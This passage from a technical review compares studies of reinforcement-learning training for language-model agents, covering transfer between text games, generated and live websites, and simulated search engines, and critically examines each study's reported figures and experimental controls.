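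Xi and colleagues point to strict command checking and uninformative feedback as reasons ALFWorld is a hard target for transfer. For example, the command `take knife 1 from drawer 2` fails if the agent is standing somewhere else, the drawer is closed, the knife is in another drawer or the wording is slightly wrong. In each case, the game replies "Nothing happens". An agent that trains in ALFWorld can work out the rules over thousands of attempts, but an agent new to it has 20 turns, and every failed guess uses one.

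This can't be the whole explanation, because TextCraft is also strict and was one of the easiest targets. Xi and colleagues compare the environments on five properties, including strict checking, partial rewards and lists of valid actions, and TextCraft and ALFWorld match on all five. However, TextCraft has only three commands, while ALFWorld has more than a dozen, and TextCraft's prompt contains the exact wording of every recipe.

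*AgentGym*'s ALFWorld prompt may add to the difficulty. According to the prompt, the agent will get a list of actions every turn and must choose only from that list. But the sample list at the start of a task contains only `go to` commands, `inventory` and `look`, and Xi and colleagues classify ALFWorld as an environment without a list at each step. If they kept this prompt, an agent that followed it literally would walk around the room and never pick anything up. Training in ALFWorld would soon teach the agent to ignore the rule, but training elsewhere would not. Retesting the same policies with a corrected prompt would show how much of the poor transfer the prompt causes.

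### Do agents come to depend on a list of actions?

Training on BabyAI produced the worst result in the table, cutting the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent came to rely on BabyAI's list of available actions, became worse at long-term reasoning, and then could not produce valid actions in environments without such a list.

Their own results fit this explanation poorly. The 3B model trained with the same lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. In ALFWorld, the pattern was reversed: the 3B model fell from 13.2 to 4.5, and the 7B model rose slightly. If the lists were the main cause, one would expect both models to get worse in the same environments. Each model was trained only once, so chance differences between runs could explain some of this pattern.

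Two agents trained in BabyAI, with a list at every step, after first training in another environment. The agent that had already mastered WebShop kept almost the same WebShop score, moving from 86.5 to 86.4, while the agent that had first trained in TextCraft dropped from 38.3 to 23.0 in WebShop. Reliance on lists might harm only agents that don't yet know an environment well, in which case the effect would be limited.

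The Stanford student project mentioned earlier tested this explanation directly. The students trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in BabyAI. One received the list of valid actions at every turn, while the other saw only general examples of the command format. The table gives each version's BabyAI scores, tested with and without the list, and its ALFWorld success rates.

| Training in BabyAI | BabyAI, with list | BabyAI, without list | ALFWorld |
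|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 18.8% | 1.3% |
| With a list at every turn | 32.1% | 27.3% | 1.3% |
| With format examples only | 32.3% | 28.1% | 1.3% |

The BabyAI results are more informative. Practice with the list did not make the model more dependent on it, since removing the list lowered the untrained model's score by 8.5 points but the list-trained model's by only 4.8 and the other trained model's by 4.2.

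The students also restored a BabyAI-style list of valid actions at every turn in ALFWorld. Success stayed at 1.3%, whether the list contained up to 15 randomly chosen valid actions or, in a follow-up, all of them. They conclude that the problem is the strategy the model learned, because BabyAI rewards going straight to a visible object, whereas ALFWorld requires searching and remembering. In one attempt, the agent had to heat an apple and put it in the bin. It found no apple in the fridge, took a potato instead and kept trying to use it. It also tried to cool the potato with `refrigerator 1`, although the game calls the appliance `fridge 1`.

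The ALFWorld result from this small project shows very little. The test used 80 games, so 1.3% is a single success. With a score that could hardly fall, the students could not have reproduced the loss in ALFWorld that Xi and colleagues found for the 3B model. Their training also improved the BabyAI score by only 5 points, compared with 25 in the larger study, and a model that has learned so little may not have had time to become dependent on the list. The list was supposed to explain the 7B model's loss in WebShop, which the students did not test. The project weakens the explanation without ruling it out. Repeating the comparison with the 7B model and WebShop would be a much better test.

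### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment until it stopped improving, then in a second. They did this for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. The next table shows how well the model kept its performance in the first environment.

| First environment | Score after first training | Then WebShop | Then SearchQA | Then TextCraft | Then ALFWorld | Then BabyAI |
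|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 86.5 | – | 85.1 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| SearchQA | 46.1 | 46.2 | – | 46.2 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
| TextCraft | 80.9 | 77.0 | 71.6 | – | 76.5 | 74.9 |
| ALFWorld | 92.0 | 87.8 | 90.6 | 91.2 | – | 85.6 |
| BabyAI | 88.8 | 90.7 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 89.3 | – |

The average loss was 2 points. WebShop and BabyAI scores barely fell, but TextCraft scores fell by 4 to 9 points. The abstract describes the forgetting as "minimal", which is true of most pairs but not all.

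The claim that the model does at least as well in the second environment as one trained only there is less accurate. It holds for 5 of the 20 pairs, and over all pairs the model scored an average of 2.3 points lower than one trained only in the second environment. The worst case was BabyAI after ALFWorld, where it scored 75.6 instead of 88.8. This is still a good result for a developer who needs one agent for two known environments, since the agent keeps nearly all of both skills. But training in the first environment did not generally raise the model's score in the second.

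Training in a second environment also added little to zero-shot transfer. Averaged over all 20 pairs, scores in the three environments the model had not trained in were 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 points after training in one environment. Some pairs did much better than average. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 53.0, the highest for any policy that had not trained in WebShop.

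The order of training could make a large difference. The model scored 40.6 in TextCraft after training in BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.0 after the reverse order, which is below the untrained model's 33.6. Xi and colleagues suggest that moving from an easy environment to a hard one helps, but they base this on one pair of environments. The difference was larger for another pair. Training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered the BabyAI score to 49.7, while the reverse order raised it to 76.3. Without repeated runs, it is hard to distinguish an effect of order from chance.

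They extended the sequence to all five environments and compared it with mixed training, in which the model practises on tasks from all five in random order. The two performed about equally well in the two sequences they show, although ALFWorld and SearchQA skills faded more during the long sequences. The results appear only as lines in a chart, so the exact differences are unknown. They are evidence that one model can learn all five environments, but they don't measure transfer to a new one, because none was held out for testing.

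### Learning from a score for every move

Because GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit, it may reinforce habits that don't transfer. *CAST* (Credit Assignment from Solver Teachers) addresses this by training agents on games for which a conventional program, called a solver, can rate each move. The games are Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles out of the way of a red car. *CAST* trains a separate policy on each game, starting each time from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

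Let $N(s)$ be the amount of work that remains in state $s$, such as the smallest number of moves needed to finish the puzzle. The method adds a score for the latest move to the usual group-relative advantage:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = A_i + 0.1\,h\big(N(s_t) - N(s_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage for the whole attempt, and $h$ reduces extreme values and puts the scores on a common scale. In the Sokoban puzzle described earlier, five moves remain. Moving up pushes the box in the right direction and leaves four moves, so the difference is 1. Walking into a wall changes nothing and scores 0. If the player moves up twice, the second move pushes the box against the top wall, where it can never reach the target. That move scores −4, because the player was four moves from success and can no longer succeed. Ordinary GRPO would give both upward moves the same credit.

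The cleanest comparison is with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that *CAST* builds on. Each table entry gives the success rate with DAPO alone, then with the solver's scores added. The untrained model completed 30.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 18.8% of WebShop tasks. All trained scores are averages over three training runs.

| Training game | In the game | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 71.9 → 77.0 | 37.3 → 38.4 | 17.5 → 23.2 |
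| Minesweeper | 29.8 → 44.7 | 35.2 → 33.9 | 18.8 → 25.1 |
| Rush Hour | 32.5 → 64.7 | 18.6 → 41.4 | 13.6 → 19.7 |
| Average | 44.7 → 62.1 | 30.4 → 37.9 | 16.6 → 22.7 |

Agents trained with the solver's scores beat the untrained model in all six transfer results, even though shopping and household chores are very different from the grid puzzles they trained on. Familiarity with the shared agent loop cannot explain their advantage over the DAPO agents, which had the same practice but, on average, gained nothing in ALFWorld and lost 2 points in WebShop.

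The advantage is about 6 points for every game in WebShop, but in ALFWorld it comes entirely from Rush Hour, where DAPO did unusually badly. GSPO, another method without a solver, reached 40.0% in ALFWorld after training on Rush Hour, close to the 41.4% reached with solver scores. Rating individual moves may therefore transfer skills to ALFWorld more reliably, but it was not necessary for success there.

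A published WebShop example suggests that the agent may have learned to check a choice before an irreversible step, which is also important in Sokoban. The task is to buy a solid-wood sofa table in walnut for less than $260. The untrained model opens the page for a brown table with no choice of colour, decides that it can't search again and buys the table. The Sokoban-trained model opens the page for an unsuitable black table, goes back and searches for walnut. It then finds a table with a colour menu and selects walnut before buying.

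This example was chosen to illustrate success, so it doesn't show how often the trained model behaves this way. Counting how many purchases each model makes without selecting a required option would be more convincing. The solver-trained agents also learned much more about their games, so they may have transferred better because their training worked better. Comparing saved policies with equal success in the game would test this explanation.

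### Why one study found gains and the other losses

Liu and colleagues found losses in 16 of 18 cases, while Xi and colleagues found gains in 28 of 40. Part of the difference comes from the choice of environments. TextCraft and BabyAI, where every transferred score rose, were not in Liu and colleagues' earlier study. But the results also disagree for the two environments that both studies used.

| Starting model | ALFWorld score, before and after WebShop training | WebShop score, before and after ALFWorld training |
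|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, RL checkpoint | 25.8 → 10.8 | 34.4 → 15.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, SFT checkpoint | 21.9 → 17.0 | 38.3 → 30.5 |
| Xi and colleagues, 3B | 13.2 → 23.1 | 15.3 → 21.9 |
| Xi and colleagues, 7B | 26.6 → 24.1 | 28.6 → 34.3 |

The starting checkpoints probably explain much of the disagreement in the WebShop results, because the Qwen models, unlike Liu and colleagues' Llama, had no recent training on shopping tasks to forget. A model may also lose a skill most easily when it has only partly learned it. The RL checkpoint, which had trained briefly on WebShop, lost more than half its score there after training in ALFWorld, whereas the 7B Qwen model that had mastered WebShop lost only half a point.

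The RL checkpoint's drop in score on ALFWorld, where it had never trained, is harder to explain. The checkpoint started at almost the same score as the 7B Qwen model, but it fell 15 points after WebShop training, while the Qwen model fell only 2. The two model families may respond differently to RL, but this is a guess because neither study tested the other's models.

The prompts could also matter. Most of Xi and colleagues' environments, unlike Liu and colleagues', did not list the valid actions at every step, so the untrained models had to work out more of the commands. Training in any environment might reduce basic errors in writing commands, which would help more when there is no list. This could explain why Xi and colleagues found more gains, but not why Liu and colleagues found such large losses.

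Turn limits also differed. Agents in the earlier study had up to 50 turns in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, while Xi and colleagues allowed 20 in every environment during testing. A limit of 20 is tight for ALFWorld, where an agent may have to open many cupboards. Training that makes an agent waste fewer turns would raise its success rate there, even if it had learned nothing about household tasks. Speed matters less with a limit of 50 turns.

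Xi and colleagues gave partial credit in WebShop, which may have made their gains there look larger than those of Liu and colleagues, who counted only perfect purchases. Before training, the 3B model scored below 16 in WebShop, TextCraft and ALFWorld, so its scores could not fall far. But the 7B model started higher and had almost the same average gain, so low baselines are not the main reason for the gains.

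Like the earlier study, *CAST* lists the valid actions and counts only complete successes, but it starts from an ordinary Qwen model without extra preparation. With plain GRPO, its average scores fell by 3.0 points in ALFWorld and 1.3 points in WebShop, which puts these changes between the results of the two larger studies. One possible explanation is that preparatory training increased the losses in one of those studies, while partial credit and missing action lists increased the gains in the other. The three studies differ in too many ways to confirm this. A good first test would be to rerun the existing 7B policies in ALFWorld with 50 turns and a list of valid actions, and see whether the WebShop-trained policy still scores about as well as the untrained model.

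## From generated websites to real websites

Liu et al. and Xi et al. trained their agents in a handful of hand-built environments. Software can now generate hundreds of practice websites, which may better prepare agents for sites they have never seen. Several projects from 2026 tried this, some by having a model predict each page and others by having a model write the code for a working site. Besides the method, their results depend on whether the test sites were really new, whether a stronger model supplied the skill, and how much the agent could already do.

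### Pages predicted by a model

In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to simulate websites. As in DreamGym, there is no actual website behind the simulation. The models generate each page's full accessibility tree instead of a short abstract state.

Xiao and colleagues describe their training data as more than a million real-world trajectories, but by their own breakdown, only about 417,000 of the 1.06 million examples fit that description. About 548,000 of the others are chats, questions and answers, and verbal descriptions of page changes. The remaining 94,000 are attempts at synthetic tasks, which the breakdown does not count as real-world data. Most of the 417,000 trajectories come from crawlers that clicked at random for 3 to 10 steps per site. They still far outnumber the few thousand recordings behind each DreamGym simulator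 and cover far more sites.

To generate practice for an agent, Xiao and colleagues start with a seed task, such as booking a flight to London on 15 March. A language model turns it into a vague goal, such as booking a flight with no set destination or date. An agent pursues this goal in WebWorld, a simulator that generates the pages as the agent browses. A language model then reads the attempt and writes a specific task that fits what happened. The agent attempts this new task, and only successful attempts go into the training set. Writing the specific task afterwards presumably helps because WebWorld might never generate a flight to London on the right day.

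The researchers fine-tuned two models on 8,000 of these trajectories and tested them on WebArena and on MiniWob++, a set of small, simplified web tasks. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Qwen3-14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWob++ | 49.4 → 59.3 | 54.9 → 63.2 |
| WebArena, overall | 9.8 → 20.7 | 15.1 → 24.3 |
| – e-commerce | 17.1 → 20.7 | 15.4 → 24.0 |
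| – GitLab | 9.4 → 21.4 | 15.4 → 32.7 |
| – forum | 5.0 → 23.3 | 6.3 → 21.0 |
| – other | 18.2 → 17.5 | 18.3 → 17.6 |

The 8B model's reported gain of 10.9 points on WebArena is probably too high, because its starting score of 9.8% does not fit its scores on the individual sites. If the sites are weighted to roughly reproduce the other overall scores in the table, the untrained 8B model scores 14 to 16%, which would make the gain 5 to 7 points. The 14B model's figures are consistent, so its gain of 9.2 points is safer to quote.

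Both models improved greatly on the forum and GitLab tasks but not at all on the "other" tasks. One reason may be that the prompt used to generate the specific tasks includes two examples that closely resemble WebArena tasks: voting down the top five technology posts and finding the driving time from Pittsburgh to Philadelphia. The generated tasks may therefore have been unusually similar to the test tasks, at least for the forum.

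The agent that produced the 8,000 successful attempts could also explain much of the gain. Xiao and colleagues do not name it. If it was a much stronger model, the Qwen models may simply have learned to imitate it, and its attempts on real sites might have taught them just as much. Having Qwen3-8B generate its own training attempts would settle this.

The researchers report that WebWorld tends to produce overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action, so the filter for successful attempts keeps some that would have failed on a real site. Because WebArena's sites are copies and MiniWoB++ is artificial, neither test shows how the agents would do on the live web.

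### A simulator's generalisation and an agent's

Xiao and colleagues also report that WebWorld generalises to code, games, desktop programs and software services. This result applies only to the simulator, because they tested no agent in these environments.

The experiment compared WebWorld with an ordinary Qwen3 model after fine-tuning both on recordings from the new environments. GPT-4o then scored their predictions from 0 to 1 for correctness and realism.

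| Environment | 1,500 examples, Qwen3 / WebWorld | 3,000 examples, Qwen3 / WebWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Software services | 0.09 / 0.30 | 0.26 / 0.29 |
| Code | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.47 |
| Games | 0.25 / 0.47 | 0.37 / 0.52 |
| Desktop programs | 0.32 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.72 |

Learning to predict web pages clearly gave the simulator an early advantage, but for software services that advantage almost vanished with 3,000 examples. The comparison is not zero-shot. The game results may also be too high for both models, because the same ALFWorld file of 3,119 examples is listed in both the training and test data.

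A simulator that adapts quickly would make it easier to build practice environments in a new domain. Researchers would still need to test whether an agent trained on simulated web pages could play a game or fix a program.

### Sites built as state machines

*AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds each practice site from a finite state machine, a complete list of the states the site can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. A state is the current page plus a few variables, such as the search query or the contents of the cart. Each action has preconditions, which must be met before it is allowed, and effects, which are the changes it makes.

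Take an invented shop with one product, where the variable "size" starts out empty. The product page allows three actions.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choose S | None | Size becomes S |
| Choose M | None | Size becomes M |
| Add to cart | Size is not empty | Opens the cart page and keeps the size |

The task is to put a size M in the cart, so the goal is the state (cart, M). A program finds the shortest solution by exploring all states one action away from the start, then all states two actions away, and so on. The agent starts at (product, empty) and cannot add anything to the cart yet, so the first action can only lead to the new states (product, S) and (product, M). A second action can reach (cart, S) or the goal, (cart, M), so the shortest solution is to choose M and add it to the cart. To check any other attempt, the program only has to read the final page and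 size, which a person or model judging from screenshots would have to infer.

GPT-5.1 writes the state machine and Gemini 3 Pro turns it into a working site. A script then replays every solution on the site and discards those that fail. Wu and colleagues obtained 11,663 working trajectories on 29 sites this way, at about four cents per trajectory.

However, the agent never practised freely on these sites. Wu and colleagues split 1,215 selected solutions into single steps and added exercises in locating buttons and other elements, for a total of about 16,000 training examples. In each, the model proposes an action and earns one point for the right type of action, one for clicking inside the right element and one for the correct format. The training uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, but it resembles imitation because the agent never sees the consequences of a mistake. If the solution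 calls for typing, the published reward formula gives full marks for typing any text.

Wu and colleagues tested the agents on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, with a limit of 15 actions. They kept the nine most stable sites, and the percentages imply 353 tasks in all.

| Site | Tasks | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | After AutoWebWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Dictionary | 43 | 16.3% | 60.5% |
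| Hugging Face | 37 | 0% | 32.4% |
| BBC | 32 | 6.3% | 31.3% |
| Coursera | 40 | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Apple | 32 | 15.6% | 25.0% |
| Wolfram Alpha | 46 | 4.3% | 23.9% |
| arXiv | 42 | 2.4% | 21.4% |
| Google Maps | 40 | 0% | 15.0% |
| Google Flights | 41 | 0% | 7.3% |
| Overall | 353 | 5.6% | 27.4% |

The agent improved on every site, which is good evidence that practice on generated sites helps on live ones. It also beat UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model specialised in operating graphical interfaces, but only by about three tasks.

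The spread suggests that simple, common routines transfer best. Looking up a word in a dictionary takes a search box and a page of text, which almost every site has. Flight searches need date pickers and several linked fields, and a limit of 15 actions leaves little room for error. The subject of the practice site mattered less, since Google Flights had the lowest score even though a generated site imitating Skyscanner, a flight-search service, supplied 1,300 of the verified trajectories. Other models did even worse on Google Flights, so the step limit may be the main obstacle. Repeating the test with 50 actions would show whether the agent had learned to search for flights but ran out of steps.

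Part of the gain probably comes from learning to answer in the required form. The agent scored 3.9% with 8 training examples and 17.6% with 256, but needed about 16,000 more to reach 27.4%, so more than half of the improvement came from the first 256 examples. Gemini 3 Pro was capable enough to build the practice sites but scored only 5.5% on this test, so a low score here can reflect the test's conditions more than a model's ability to use websites.

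One test site, Coursera, is also one of the sites that AutoWebWorld imitated. Without it, the overall score drops only from 27.4% to 27.1%. A teacher model is unlikely to explain the score, because the search program produced the actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did write a line of reasoning for each step, but the reward does not depend on reasoning.

### Working sites, and a test beyond the browser

*INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates working websites for the agent to practise on. A language model receives a short description of a site, such as an online bookshop, and a screenshot of an existing page to guide the style. The model first invents tasks for the site, then works out what data and functions those tasks require, and finally writes the code. Automatic tests check each function, and the model repairs whatever fails, for up to eight rounds.

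It also writes a program that scores each task with partial credit. For a task about subscribing to a restaurant's newsletter, the agent earns 0.35 for submitting a valid address with the weekly specials selected, 0.30 if the site has stored a matching record, and 0.35 for the final confirmation. Partial credit gives GRPO more tasks to learn from. In a trial with 4,000 tasks and four attempts at each, the attempts earned different rewards on 767 tasks with partial credit and on only 174 without it.

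Zhang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 600 tasks and tested it on live sites in Online-Mind2Web, desktop programs in OSWorld and phone apps in MobileWorld. As a control, they repeated the training with the same number of tasks on sites written by the coding agent Claude Code, which used the same underlying model, GPT-5.

| Test | Before training | After InfiniteWeb sites | After Claude Code sites |
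|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 23.0% | 28.7% | 23.7% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 24.5% | 31.4% | 25.2% |
| MobileWorld (phone) | 6.4% | 10.3% | 5.1% |

The Claude Code sites are one of the most useful controls in this literature. If any RL in a browser were enough to improve an agent's habits, training on these sites should have helped as well, but it barely did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to quality, since these sites averaged 4.9 pages, compared with 12.6, and their functions were less complete. A simpler possible explanation is that every attempt may fail on a site with broken functions, which leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. Comparing the number of tasks with differing rewards in each condition would help separate the two explanations.

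OSWorld includes some browser tasks, in Chrome, where the score rose from 22.9% to 36.9%. But scores also rose substantially outside the browser, in the image editor GIMP (51.9% to 69.2%) and in operating-system tasks (34.8% to 45.8%). They hardly changed in the spreadsheet, presentation and video programs. This pattern would make sense if web practice had improved the agent's general behavior without teaching it anything about spreadsheets.

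To see what training had changed, Zhang and colleagues looked at desktop tasks that the original model failed in every run and the trained model completed in every run. One task is to switch the code editor VS Code to Arabic. The original model scrolls through the list of languages, does not see Arabic and gives up after 5 steps. The trained model tries other ways for 15 steps and finds it. In another task, the original model attaches a file to an email, then opens and closes the file picker until its steps run out. The trained model attaches the file, saves the draft and stops.

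Persistence and knowing when to stop are the kind of reusable habits that Chen and colleagues meant by domain-agnostic behaviour. However, the examples were selected for success, and UI-TARS could already operate desktop programs before this training, completing 63% of the VS Code tasks. The web practice may have made existing skills more reliable, which is a smaller achievement than transferring a new skill from websites to a desktop.

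The agent learned from its own attempts, without teacher demonstrations, and programs supplied the rewards. The descriptions and screenshots come from a large public web crawl, which could include sites in Online-Mind2Web. This overlap is a minor concern because the generated sites have their own content and code.

### Practice on live sites

By contrast, the agent in *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) practises on the live web. The researchers merged ten existing collections of tasks and used GPT-4o to split some of the harder tasks into easier ones. For the test set, they chose 1,167 tasks, each from a different website, then deleted every training task on those sites. That left 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 sites.

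Bai and colleagues' split is stricter than the usual practice of setting aside a whole benchmark. They point out that benchmarks often share websites, so an agent can encounter a test site during training even if the test tasks are new. Their split still doesn't guarantee an unfamiliar kind of site, since an agent tested on one small online shop will have practised on many others.

The success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads screenshots, rose from 26.2% to 42.9% after training with a simple form of RL. The training used only attempts that GPT-4o judged successful and ignored actions that left the screen unchanged. It used no demonstrations from a stronger model. GPT-4o completed only 27.1% of the test tasks itself, so the agent's skill can hardly have come from GPT-4o. However, the agent could have learned to give answers that GPT-4o tends to accept, which could have raised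 its test scores because they came from the same kind of evaluation.

Bai and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of facts that the judge has to verify. In one task with a difficulty of 9, the agent has to find a piano concert by a Chopin Competition prize winner, along with details of the pianist and the event. Tasks with one to three facts count as easy and make up about 80% of the collection. The next table shows the best test score for each training regime.

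| Training tasks | Best score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly medium and hard, half of the subject areas removed | 31.0% | – |
| Mostly medium and hard, all subject areas | 34.5% | +3.5 |
| Easy only | 36.9% | +2.4 |
| All difficulties in their natural proportions | 38.2% | +1.3 |
| The same, with fewer steps allowed per attempt | 42.9% | +4.7 |

Training on more subject areas helped the agent. Task repetition does not explain the difference, because even with half of the subject areas removed, about 150,000 tasks remained, and the agent made only about 36,000 attempts. Scoring the removed areas separately would show whether the agent also improved on kinds of site it had never practised on.

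More surprisingly, an agent trained only on easy tasks did better than one trained mainly on harder ones, probably because the easy tasks cover many more websites. Adding harder tasks in their natural proportions raised the score by another 1.3 points, but this is within the margin of error, since each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points on the 1,167 test tasks. Bai and colleagues also picked the highest point of each curve on the test set itself, so all five scores are slightly inflated.

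The largest single gain, almost 5 points, came from lowering the step limits for easy, medium and hard tasks from 15, 30 and 45 to 10, 20 and 30. The shorter limits favour attempts that go straight to the goal, and the agent then learns from those.

### Generated sites against recordings of real ones

None of these projects trained the same model on both generated and real sites. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used Claude Code to write more than 2,500 practice sites and recorded the network traffic of real sites so that an agent could revisit them offline. It compared RL on each type of site, starting from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the same model as in WebGym. All three tests in the table use live websites.

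| Test | Untrained | Recorded real sites | Generated sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| DeepShop (shopping) | 24.1% | 35.8% | 34.2% |
| WebTailBench (less common tasks) | 21.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% |

Generated sites did at least as well as recordings overall, and mixing the two brought no further improvement. This does not show that realism is useless, because the generated sites, though less realistic, were more interactive. A recording can only replay captured responses, so an agent that tries something new may get no response. Kar and colleagues also kept only the recordings in which a 32-billion-parameter model had completed the task, which removed tasks beyond that model's ability.

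The generated sites had another advantage on Online-Mind2Web because they were designed around its tasks, although the agent did not see those tasks. To decide which skills the sites should exercise, Kar and colleagues had the 32B model attempt the tasks and GPT-5.2 list the skills involved, such as choosing dates or using a map. The generated sites were also ahead on WebTailBench, which was not used to make that list, so this advantage cannot fully explain their lead.

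The same 32B model also served as a teacher: before RL, the smaller model imitated 51,700 of its successful attempts at tasks from a collection spanning 146,000 real websites. Kar and colleagues don't mention removing the test sites from this collection. The agent had therefore already learned from real websites, possibly including some in the tests, before it trained on generated ones. However, RL contributed more than imitation to the gain on Online-Mind2Web at every model size.

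On 250 new generated sites, the trained agent's score rose from 56.9% to 70.6%, a gain of 13.7 points. The average gain on the three live tests was 10.8 points. Most of the improvement carried over to live sites, but the imitation stage makes it hard to tell how much of it came from training on generated sites. A cleaner experiment would train Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on generated sites alone, without the imitation stage, and test it on WebGym's 1,167 unseen websites, where the agent trained on the live web scored 42.9%.

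## From invented worlds to real search and tool use

Whether the content is invented hardly matters when an agent is learning to click and type on a generated website. It matters much more for a search agent, which answers questions with the help of a search engine, as in SearchQA, because language models already know many facts about the real world. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *SearchGym* that Qwen2.5-7B answered 41% of the questions in the trivia collection TriviaQA without searching. RL for search agents normally rewards only the final answer, so a remembered answer gets the same reward as one the agent looked up. If the facts are invented, the agent can't answer from memory and, apart from lucky guesses, has to search well to get a reward.

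### What memory adds to a search score

In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained search agents on real questions, with a simulator model in place of Google. The simulator's prompt contained the question, the correct answer, the agent's query and an instruction to write either useful or useless documents. The share of useless documents rose during training. A 3B Qwen model averaged 8.8% on seven question sets before training, 34.5% after training with the best simulator, and 32.8% after training with Google. Every agent used Google in the test, so simulated search can prepare an agent for real search.

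However, a 3B model trained on the same questions without a search engine reached 18.5%. More than a third of the improvement therefore required no searching and must have come from better reasoning, answer formatting or use of memory.

*MemGym* (2026) is meant to test whether agents can retain information over many turns, but in an early trial, models without access to the earlier turns still scored 0.70 to 0.85 out of 1 because they had already learned the answers. After the designers replaced real names and numbers with invented ones, the average score without memory was 0.113. They also fixed the answer checker and the retry procedure, so the invented facts may not explain the whole drop.

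### Qwen-AgentWorld's fictional databases

In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team introduced Qwen-AgentWorld, a pair of simulator models with 35 and 397 billion parameters. The team trained them on more than 10 million recorded trajectories from seven kinds of environment, including search engines, command-line terminals and Android phones (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, *Qwen-AgentWorld*, 2026).

The simulator is worst at predicting search results. GPT-5.2 scored the larger model's predictions against real observations and gave them 38 out of 100 for search and 68 for software engineering. No model can predict exactly what a live search engine will return. This matters less in a fictional world, because there are no real results to contradict and the simulator only has to stay consistent with the facts in its instructions.

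Zuo and colleagues built 1,000 invented worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows. They collected real documents on a subject, designed tables in the same style and had a language model fill them with invented facts. A database query then extracted an answer, and the system wrote a question to match it. One world contains a 2029 smartphone ranking with real brands but invented models. Automatic checks tested whether the facts were plausible and whether a real search would find them.

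The simulator's instructions also require search snippets to "tease information without fully answering". Each page of results mixes relevant entries with background material. If the agent wants the price of every phone in the ranking, for example, a snippet might mention a price list without giving the prices. The agent then has to open the page with a separate extraction command and may need several searches to complete the list.

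The test was WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent fills in a table with facts from the real web. The score, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of the agent's entries that are correct, with coverage $C$, the share of the correct entries that it found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

If a table should have 20 entries and the agent supplies 16, 12 of them correct, then $P$ is 0.75, $C$ is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. Item F1 is computed over single entries, and row F1 over whole rows.

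| Agent | Item F1, before → after | Row F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 35B | 34.0 → 50.3 | 13.7 → 24.2 |
| 397B | 70.1 → 74.0 | 45.7 → 51.7 |

The agents trained only on simulated searches, so they transferred what they learned to the real web. The 35B model gained far more than the other model on single entries, partly because it had more room to improve. On complete rows, the two models improved more similarly, each closing 11 or 12% of the gap to a perfect score. Some of the gain may not depend on search practice, since training the smaller agent itself to predict observations also raised its WideSearch score.

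### Practice with a simulated or a live search engine

Zuo and colleagues also trained the 35B agent with a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, its item F1 reached 45.6, compared with 50.3 for the agent that practised in fictional worlds. Both agents reduced their searches from about 5 per attempt to about 3.5. The agent in the fictional worlds increased its page extractions from 2.5 per attempt to 4, while the one with live search reduced them from 2.5 to 1.5.

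Real snippets often contain enough to answer a question, so the agent with live search learned to skip the full page. This saves time on simple questions but probably lowers its score on WideSearch, where many table entries appear only in the body of a page.

The result does not establish that simulated search is better practice in general. The fictional answers don't exist online, so the agent with live search must have practised on different questions and facts, as well as different snippets. Live practice might also have caught up after step 60. A more informative experiment would keep the live search engine but shorten its snippets. If page extraction and F1 both rose, the benefit would come from withholding information, and the fictional facts would be unnecessary.

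*SearchGym* offers some independent evidence about opening pages. Its fictional world has about 3,600 documents, and a search returns only snippets and addresses. On two hard live-web tests, a 7B Qwen agent trained there opened 0.90 pages per question, compared with 0.07 for ASearcher, an agent of the same size trained on the live web. The SearchGym agent also ran fewer searches, 3.7 instead of 5.9. With four attempts per question, it solved 49% of xbench-DeepSearch, compared with ASearcher's 32%. On GAIA, it led by only four questions out of 103.

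Zhang and colleagues then retrained their agent in a version of the world where every search returned the full documents. Although this agent received more text, it averaged 52.3% on multi-step Wikipedia questions, compared with 60.0% for the agent that had to choose which pages to open. Choosing pages seems to be useful practice, although both scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint of each run.

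### Simulation without control

Zuo and colleagues compared controlled and uncontrolled simulators for tool use but not for search, because their fictional search worlds had strict instructions from the start. The agent practised with simulated software tools and then used real ones in two benchmarks, Tool Decathlon and MCPMark. In the controlled version, the simulator's instructions described hidden details such as database contents and permissions, defined the final state that counts as success, and called for obstacles such as errors and incomplete results.

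| 35B agent | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| After uncontrolled simulation | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| After controlled simulation | 36.1% | 33.8% |

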